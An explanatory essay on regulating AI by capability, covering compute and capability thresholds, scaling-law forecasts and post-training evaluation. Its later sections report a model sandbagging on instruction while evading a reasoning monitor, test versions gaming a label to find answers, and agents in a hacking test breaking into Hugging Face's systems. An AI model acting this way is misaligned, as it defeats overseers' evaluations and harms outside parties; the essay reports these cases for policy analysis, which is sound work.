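# Regulating AI by capability: when capabilities can be known, what it costs to find out, and who pays

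## The objection and the terms it uses

Under capability-based regulation, legislators decide which AI models a law covers by what the models can do, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a pathogen. The approach comes up mostly for general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and people put to many uses, and especially for the most advanced of these, called "frontier models". It is one part of a large body of AI lawmaking. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making systems, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

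Any law that singles out some models needs a regulatory trigger, meaning the property of a model or company that brings it under a legal duty. A model that meets the trigger is a covered model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that nobody can obey or enforce a rule about a class of products without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the trigger is vague, companies may take on duties they do not have, or miss duties they do have and pay penalties, and the public pays for the extra litigation and gets less protection.

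Most triggers are thresholds, rules that compare some quantity with a set value. Such rules are common outside AI. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Reserve scrutinizes banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely than smaller ones.

### What a law can measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts thresholds by whether the quantity belongs to the developer, to the cost of building the model, to the model itself or to its impact on the world. Five triggers matter for the objection:

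- Capability: what a model can do on a concrete task when it has adequate prompting, tools and computing time. A capability threshold is the level at which a duty begins. The nearest parallel in older law is the US limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product.
- Training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them, as Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore equals a week's work for roughly 530,000 such chips. The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25.
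- Training cost: the price of that computing. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set a floor of $100 million.
- Company revenue: a property of the developer, whatever it builds. California legislators raised the revenue line in a later bill, SB 53, from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).
- Use: how many people or businesses rely on a model, or what kinds of decision it feeds into. The EU's Digital Services Act works this way for online platforms, with extra duties from 45 million monthly users.

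In principle, capability is an appealing basis for regulation because it is closer than any input to the harm legislators want to prevent. According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of the errors in its predictions), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. All three correlations are imperfect, so a compute threshold is subject to error from all three, but a capability threshold only to error from the last. In a rough ranking of possible metrics, they rate the correlation with risk as medium for training compute and medium to high for capability evaluations.

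Capability is still a proxy for risk. The harm from a model's hacking skill depends on how many people want to misuse it and whether defenders gain as much from it as attackers. Estimating risk directly is an alternative, but Heim and Koessler consider the methods highly immature, and a trigger based on actual harm comes too late to prevent that harm.

Some people who write about AI law support the idea. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that legislators start from a threshold that matches their purpose, such as test results for a particular skill if they want to discourage its misuse. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds it appealing to base the definition of a frontier model on the level of risk. The Center for Data Innovation has urged Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition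 based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly.

### How people test a model

A capability evaluation is any test of what a model can do, and these tests vary widely in cost and depth. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that gives a model a numerical score. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs search for harmful behaviour or weaknesses, for example by writing prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's models, records or safety practices against stated criteria. In a human trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help.

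All of these except paperwork audits depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill, or because the tester gave it a poor prompt and no tools.

### When each trigger becomes known

The triggers become measurable at different points in a model's life, and this is where the trouble with capability starts.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer can know |
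|---|---|---|
| Plan | The developer chooses the model's design, the training data and the budget | Company revenue, from the accounts; training compute and training cost, as estimates |
| Main training run | The model acquires its general abilities from a very large dataset | Early capability results from unfinished versions; at the end, the actual compute and cost |
| Post-training | The developer refines the model on narrower data and human feedback, and teaches it to use tools | Capability of the version meant for release, through evaluation |
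| Release | Customers and the public begin to use the model | Number of users and kinds of use |
| Later modification | The developer or other people train the model further, or find better prompts and tools for it | Changed capability, if somebody tests again |

Developers can estimate compute at the planning stage from the model's design and the amount of training data. They have good reason to get the estimate right, because training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Revenue can be measured without a model. Capability evaluations require a model to test, and Heim and Koessler list them as possible before release but not before development.

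*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls the point at which a quantity becomes measurable its "determination time". According to the report, developers can prepare better if they learn early that a law covers them, and some duties make little sense if they find out late. For example, a developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it discovers only after release that those rules applied.

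The last row of the table is a complication, because a model's capability can change after the main training run ends. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset), tools or better prompting, can raise capability by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent of the main run's compute. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can make these improvements without telling the developer.

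### The objection and its sources

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) state the objection in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that argues for compute as a first filter. In section III.F they compare compute thresholds with capability evaluations and list the drawbacks of relying on capabilities alone: capabilities are hard to measure, there is no standard method, outsiders have trouble verifying the results, and developers may find ways to game the tests.

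The final drawback they list is uncertainty and expense. At present, they write, "the capabilities of a model can only reliably be determined ex post" (once the model exists), so developers have difficulty predicting whether the law will apply to them. In-depth evaluations such as red-teaming and audits are also expensive and slow, which may constrain small organisations, academics and individuals.

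Pistillo and colleagues rely for their claim about timing on a sentence from page 35 of an earlier paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues. That paper proposed rules for models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and its appendix tries to define such models in legal terms. Because regulation might cover the development of a model as well as its release, the paper calls for a definition that permits ex ante determination, meaning that a developer should be able to find out before training whether a planned model is covered. This favours a definition based on data, algorithms and compute rather than on features of the finished model.

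Anderljung and colleagues write that nobody yet has a rigorous and reliable way to tell, before training, whether a model's abilities will be both broad and dangerous enough to call for regulation, because specific skills can appear unexpectedly in broadly capable models. They also ask for clear exemptions below some amount of compute, to avoid overburdening "small and academic developers", whose models they expect to add very little to the overall risk.

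Pistillo and colleagues support the claim about expense with two 2024 reports, one by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on evaluating foundation models, and one from Meta's Open Loop programme on red-teaming and synthetic content.

Set out as an argument, the objection has four premises:

1. People can establish a model's capabilities reliably only after training.
2. Developers therefore cannot predict whether a capability-based law will cover a model they plan to train.
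3. Thorough evaluation is expensive.
4. The expense weighs most on small organisations and academics.

The arguments about timing and money are separate. A good forecasting method would tell developers before training whether the rules would cover their model, but it wouldn't make testing cheaper. Cheaper tests would help a university department with its budget, but it still wouldn't know whether its model was covered until training was over.

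The two texts are also limited in what they claim. Both describe the state of the art when they were written, in 2023 and 2025. The sentence in *Frontier AI Regulation* concerns only capabilities that are both broad and dangerous, so it doesn't cover forecasts of a model's score on a school mathematics test. The remark about expense applies to in-depth evaluations, not simple benchmarks, and says only that the cost "may" constrain small developers. Pistillo and colleagues also don't want to drop capability from the law. They accept that it corresponds more closely to risk than compute does, and they suggest that legislators could require evaluations of models that have already crossed a compute threshold.

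### Evaluation cost and compliance cost

People who raise this objection often conflate two meanings of "expense." Evaluation cost is the cost of finding out whether a law covers a model, and compliance cost is the cost of meeting the law's duties once the model is covered.

Suppose a university laboratory trains a modest language model. Under a compute threshold, it can multiply a few numbers from its training plan to confirm that the model is far below the threshold. Under a capability threshold with no exemption for small models, the laboratory might have to test the model to show that it is harmless. It could then pay a substantial evaluation cost without ever owing a compliance cost.

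The same work can be a compliance cost or an evaluation cost, depending on how legislators write the law. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must evaluate it and assess the risks. The model is already covered because of its compute, so the required testing is a compliance cost. If coverage depended on the test result instead, the same testing would be an evaluation cost. The cost of red-teaming therefore supports premise 3 only if developers would have to red-team to learn whether they were covered.

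The two source texts do not always keep these costs separate. Anderljung and colleagues say one advantage of a compute threshold is that developers who can afford that much computing can probably afford compliance too. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar point about compute, but their complaint in section III.F is about the price of the evaluations. Reducing one cost may not reduce the other. Lighter duties would not help a small developer who must first pay for tests to learn whether any duties apply, whereas a clear exemption below some amount of compute would spare that developer both the tests and the duties.

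Developers do not necessarily have to pay for evaluations themselves. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and a public body that makes such a finding can do some of the testing. If nobody determines whether the law covers a model, a cautious developer may comply anyway and so pay to meet duties that do not apply to it.

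## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

Premise 1 of the objection depends on how well people can forecast a model's capabilities before it is trained. Developers already make such forecasts, because a very large model is usually too expensive to train twice and they want to know what it will be able to do before they spend the money. They train a series of small models, find a formula, called a scaling law, that describes how the results change with model size, and use it to predict how the large model they are planning will perform.

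### The formula for loss

Scaling laws work best for predicting a model's loss. A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and described the final loss L with this formula:

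L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows, and the exponent α sets how fast.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and it shrinks in the same way as D grows.

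The developer chooses N and D when planning the model. The other five values come from fitting the formula to the small models. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

Hoffmann and colleagues made mistakes in their own fit. Their software stopped before it had found the best values, and they rounded the published exponents too much. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper and arrived at this version:

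L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For these values, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the formula gives a loss of 1.974.

Suppose a developer plans a model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla and ten times as much data. Training compute rises a hundredfold to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below 10^26. The size term falls by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.23, to 0.0366, and the data term falls by a factor of 2.32 to 0.0324. The predicted loss is 1.886, about 4 per cent lower than Chinchilla's. The model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 15.2 per cent, up from 13.9 per cent.

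Even without rounding, the original values give 1.806 for the same plan. The two forecasts differ by 0.08, nearly as much as the whole improvement the corrected formula predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Later work confirms that the main difficulty is predicting far beyond the data. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicts poorly outside the range of models it was fitted to, and it does worse as the gap in compute widens. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings. They could not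 fit a reliable law when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. These runs need little compute, since a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip. However, independent sets of runs gave very different values of E, so forecasts that agreed closely near the data diverged further out.

With enough care, developers can forecast loss across much larger increases in compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, based on models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at any partial results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

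### From loss to success on a task

Legislators want to know what a model can do, and they can't necessarily learn that from a good forecast of its loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to any one capability. If a skill affects the prediction of one token in a million, a model can acquire it with almost no change in loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical loss performed very differently on tasks.

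Loss and capabilities are more closely linked when models are trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that such models have similar capabilities when their loss is equal, whatever their size or design. They warn that changing the data breaks this link, and developers often do that from one generation of models to the next.

Scoring adds a second difficulty. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets the point only if it rates the right option above every wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and one wrong option 0.45, and a larger model gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The larger model predicts the right answer much better, and so has a lower loss on it, but both models score zero. A slightly better model would get the point. Over many questions, these changes from zero to one often produce an S-shaped curve in which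 scores stay near the level of guessing, then climb, then level off. A forecaster with results only from the flat lower part can hardly tell when the climb will begin.

The effect is strongest in tasks where many steps all have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
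|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the 50-step task rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. A small error in predicting accuracy per step can therefore become a large error in predicting success on the whole task. If a developer predicts 0.97 per step and the model reaches 0.99, an error of two percentage points, the developer expects 22 per cent success on the task and gets 60. If a law set its threshold at 50 per cent success on this task, whether it covered a model would depend on whether the model's accuracy per step was above about 0.986.

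Tests on small models also provide little warning. A model with 0.90 accuracy per step finishes the task about once in 200 attempts, so a tester who made 100 attempts would see no successes about 60 per cent of the time.

Real tasks do not follow the p^n rule exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the figures in the table.

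### The dispute over emergence

Researchers argued about sudden improvements of this kind in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which smaller models scored at about chance and larger ones did well, and called these abilities emergent. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous capabilities appear this suddenly, tests on small models may give no sign of them.

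Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring caused much of the effect. A test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so it hides gradual progress. With partial credit, the improvement often looks smooth.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pointed to the small number of models in the early studies as another cause. Five models spread over many orders of magnitude can make a steep but smooth curve look like a jump. With dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent.

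Both sides can be right about the 50-step task. Accuracy per step improves gradually, while success on the whole task shoots up.

A smooth measure is of limited help to a regulator, however. Pistillo and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, and they quote an example from *Frontier AI Regulation* about autonomous vehicles, where what matters is how often they crash. A legal capability threshold is also all-or-nothing, because a model either meets it or does not. Anyone who forecasts with a partial-credit measure must therefore convert the result to an all-or-nothing one, and Pistillo and colleagues note that it is hard to work out how the two correspond. Changing the measure also doesn't remove every jump, according to research cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

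### Average benchmark scores

A law could require a forecast of a model's average benchmark score, of whether it will have a particular dangerous capability, or of how it will rank against existing models. Most of the research on such forecasts concerns benchmark scores.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a formula in which the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as a power of compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. OpenAI describes the forecast for the third-easiest group as very accurate and those for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

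How often such forecasts succeed is uncertain. In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, passed. On the other 28, scores variously fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no trend.

They also compared two research teams' results on ten shared tasks and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, one team's scores rose steadily while the other's went up and down. The teams had formatted the test differently, among other things. One task appeared to have no trend because one team's models covered too narrow a range of loss, which explains some of the irregularity. The 39 per cent figure also comes from a strict test, which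 counts an S-shaped curve as a failure even though a better method might predict it.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, and reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows it. This is compatible with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, who agree that such formulas often exist but argue that a formula from one setting may fail in another. A team that keeps its data, methods and test format fixed may well find a reliable formula, but each team has to check it again. A regulator would therefore have difficulty publishing one formula for every developer.

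*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how a model's accuracy will change as training continues, without assuming a curve of any particular shape. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for the usual S-shaped curves. Errors of this size matter mainly for models close to a threshold. If the threshold is a score of 60 and a developer expects 40, an error of a few points changes nothing, although the error on an individual task can be much larger than the average. The method needs accuracy measurements from earlier in the run, so it can only make a forecast once training is under way, when the developer has already chosen the data and spent some of the money.

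A developer could instead forecast the highest score a model might reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For six benchmarks, it estimates a ceiling that only 2 per cent of models exceed at a given amount of training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 0.83 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, 0.54 on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 0.42 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

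Zhang and colleagues fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. If a ceiling was right, 2 per cent of the newer models should have exceeded it. The actual share differed from this by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored compute. These figures measure how often models exceeded the ceiling, not how far above it they scored. The researchers also tested only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so the result is weak evidence about models larger than any built before.

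The ceiling was stable over time on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics it kept rising, because developers found ways to get better performance from the same compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hardest MATH problems rose from 0.03 to 0.94 between the start and end of the data. A developer who relied on the early figure would have badly underestimated what a model of that size could do.

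### Models trained with reinforcement learning

The formula for loss covers only the main training run. Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that the existing scaling laws had no empirical basis for the training that comes afterwards. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that this compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's models o1 and o3. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, another model that reasons at length before answering, reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as the main run.

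The skills that improve most after the main training run are harder to forecast from it. Zhang and colleagues found that models finish the main run close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but still far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

Khatri and colleagues looked for a scaling law for this later phase. They describe a model's success rate R on held-back problems with an S-shaped curve:

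R − R0 = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, A is the highest rate the method can reach, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of the gain at three times Cmid and nine tenths at nine times Cmid.

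In one study's largest experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict results at 45,000.

These forecasts extrapolate over a much shorter range than OpenAI's forecast of loss, and they require a model that is already in training. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result does not show that the curve would predict performance on an unrelated skill. Technical details can also change the ceiling, A, which rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of one part of the calculation.

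Other studies have tried to predict one model's performance from that of others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a formula for loss on mathematics problems to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extends it to one of 72 billion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts, over a hundredfold increase in compute, for programs that learn to act in simulated environments such as the game Craftax. Forecasting how well these programs perform is much simpler than forecasting what a language model will be able to do after learning from many kinds of task.

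### One dangerous capability

None of these studies forecasts a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The closest equivalents are hard problems that small models cannot solve, and the methods are worst at predicting performance on these.

OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval left out the 15 hardest problems. It relied on problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI says that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. If small models completely lack a dangerous capability, the forecaster has no usable pass rates to extrapolate from.

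More attempts can help if the capability is rare rather than absent. A model that succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats the number of attempts as a setting researchers can adjust to make results more predictable. Repeated attempts suit programming and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of answers, but are much less practical for a laboratory task with human participants.

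Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have led to the wrong prediction. OpenAI used this example in 2023 to show that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models.

Ruan and colleagues offer the best evidence that complex abilities are predictable. They fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions and later checked them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test, they used weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out a task over many rounds.

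However, the predictions relied on each model's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which exist only after training. Forecasts from training compute alone were much less accurate. The method could reduce the number of difficult tests a finished model needs, but a developer cannot use it alone to predict whether a planned model will be dangerous. A developer could first forecast the simple scores from its own smaller models and then apply the formula, but the errors from both steps would add up.

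Ruling out a capability is sometimes easier than predicting one. A model cannot be more likely to complete a whole task than to complete its hardest step, so a low upper limit on one essential skill also limits performance on the whole task. But the limit has to remain valid until the model is finished and through any post-training enhancements, and the limit for mathematics did not remain valid.

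The evidence supports premise 1 for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* stated that no rigorous method can reliably determine them before training, and three years later that still looks right. The premise is too strong for average benchmark scores, at least when a developer keeps its methods stable and the forecast is far from the threshold.

### Rank among existing models

Some rules, such as the AI Act's provision for designating models below the compute threshold, compare a model with other models. Predicting a model's rank does not require predicting its exact score, and may be easier because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that a single factor, roughly a weighted average of their benchmark scores, explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation among 77 models. Among models that one developer had built in the same way at different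 sizes, this factor rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

A developer that builds a larger version of its own model can be fairly confident that the new one will be better overall. Comparisons between developers are less certain, because some get much more capability from the same compute. Zhang and colleagues found that some models tested straight after their main training run scored lower than others trained with less compute. Compute is also a weak predictor of a model's particular strengths. In their data, three factors explained about 95 per cent of the variation, but only one clearly rose with compute.

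Rankings from small experiments can change at larger scale. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods do better than others with little compute but worse with more. In 2026, Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the standard design for language models. One was better at every size they tested, but their prediction of whether the other would overtake it at larger sizes depended on an assumption about E, the part of the loss that scaling can't remove.

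Relative measures of performance may be easier to forecast than absolute ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports that a version of the Elo rating, used to rank chess players, was much more predictable than average reward. The tests used simulated environments, so the result may not hold for language models.

A developer that uses up-to-date methods and plans a training run much larger than any before it has good reason to expect its model to rank near the top. A mid-sized model's rank is much harder to predict, because many competitors have similar amounts of compute and differ mainly in how well they use it. The competition also changes during training, so to predict a model's rank at release, a developer must forecast other companies' models as well as its own.

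## Establishing capabilities after training

Pistillo and colleagues write that capabilities can only reliably be determined once a model exists. This implies that testing settles the question from then on, which is often true when a model is far above or below a threshold. Near the threshold, the answer depends on how hard the testers tried, how they scored the results and when they ran the tests.

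### Why absence is hard to prove

A single success can show that a model has a capability, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software. But a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and time it was given.

Testers can narrow the uncertainty about a model's success rate by repeating the test. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 attempts with no success, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 1 per cent. A model with a rate below that can still succeed for a user who makes many more attempts.

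This calculation applies only to attempts made in the same way, so it doesn't cover a better prompt or tool that nobody tried. For long tasks, even repeating the same attempt is impractical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's experts told Astra to break into a web browser with strong defences, then left it to work without guidance. It first succeeded after 29 hours. A tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure, and 300 attempts of 29 hours each, run one after another, would take almost a year.

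OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models, treats the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Successes need checking as well, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that memorised flaws had inflated the score, so it built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did well on that too, and its attacks included two flaws that nobody had reported, which are unusually good evidence because the model can't have memorised them.

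### How elicitation changes the result

According to OpenAI's framework, the company designs its tests to approximate what a determined attacker could get a model to do. Testers use the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers may also need to fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

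Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend entirely on how its refusals are scored. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The company treats a score of 80 per cent, which the experts' most common answers achieved, as a sign that a model may have reached "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, or 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

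Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. Astra is therefore below the 80 per cent line if refusals count as failures and above it under either of the other rules. To reach the line, it would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. On OpenAI's other three tests for the High level in biology, adjusting for refusals raised the scores by 4 to 15 percentage points, but none crossed the line for its test.

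A low score can also come from a misunderstanding. In another test, Astra had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the instructions did not specify how many. Astra scored zero, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20 per cent, so the zero probably reflects how Astra approached the question more than its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test software.

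Models can also deliberately perform below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, though these experiments do not show that Astra sandbags without instructions.

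If scores determine whether regulation applies, developers may have reason to prefer low ones. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn of a similar problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: limits on estimated risk could encourage artificially low estimates.

### Improvements made after the test

Even a thorough test describes the model only as it was on the day. The estimate of a 5-fold to 20-fold gain from post-training enhancements comes from Davidson and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed five kinds of enhancement:

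- giving the model tools, such as a web browser;
- better prompting;
- scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a task in many steps;
- generating several answers and selecting the best;
- generating better data for further training.

Each kind of improvement helps with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP does without it, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

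According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, these enhancements require a one-time use of less than 10 per cent of the main training run's compute in every case, and often less than 0.1 per cent. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 0.1 per cent is 10^22 FLOP, or about a week's work for 53 Nvidia A100 chips. Some methods also increase the compute needed to use the model afterwards, by up to about 100 times, because it has to produce many answers to get one good one.

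Later estimates are similar. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for models that reason at length before answering, on three benchmarks in mathematics and science. Post-training can also improve a small model considerably. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that developers raised the average score of the open model OLMoE from 35 to 48 by revising its post-training, while leaving most of the main training run unchanged.

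None of these figures measures a dangerous capability, and predictions of future gains are even weaker evidence. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* attempts such predictions but acknowledges that they involve a lot of guesswork.

The 5-fold to 20-fold range probably also overstates how much a good test before release would miss. Developers now build many of these enhancements into the product, including tools and long reasoning, so a tester can use them during the evaluation. The range is a better guide to what a test would miss if the developer ran it without tools, straight after the main training run. A test before release still cannot include enhancements that people invent later.

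### Which date should count

A capability-based law therefore has to specify when to assess a model's capabilities. The end of the main training run is the earliest point at which the run's full effect can be measured, and finding a dangerous capability at that point leaves time to prepare safeguards. But the model still lacks much of the skill that post-training will add. A law that assessed models only at this point would miss many that later become dangerous.

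Testing at release makes more sense if the aim is to protect the public from misuse, because the developer can test the version people will use. But release is too late to catch dangers that arise inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in did not require anyone outside OpenAI to have access to the agents.

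Testing after every modification would be the most accurate approach, but developers change their models constantly, and most changes barely matter. Legislators have faced this problem with compute. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. California's SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and as a derivative of the original if it used less.

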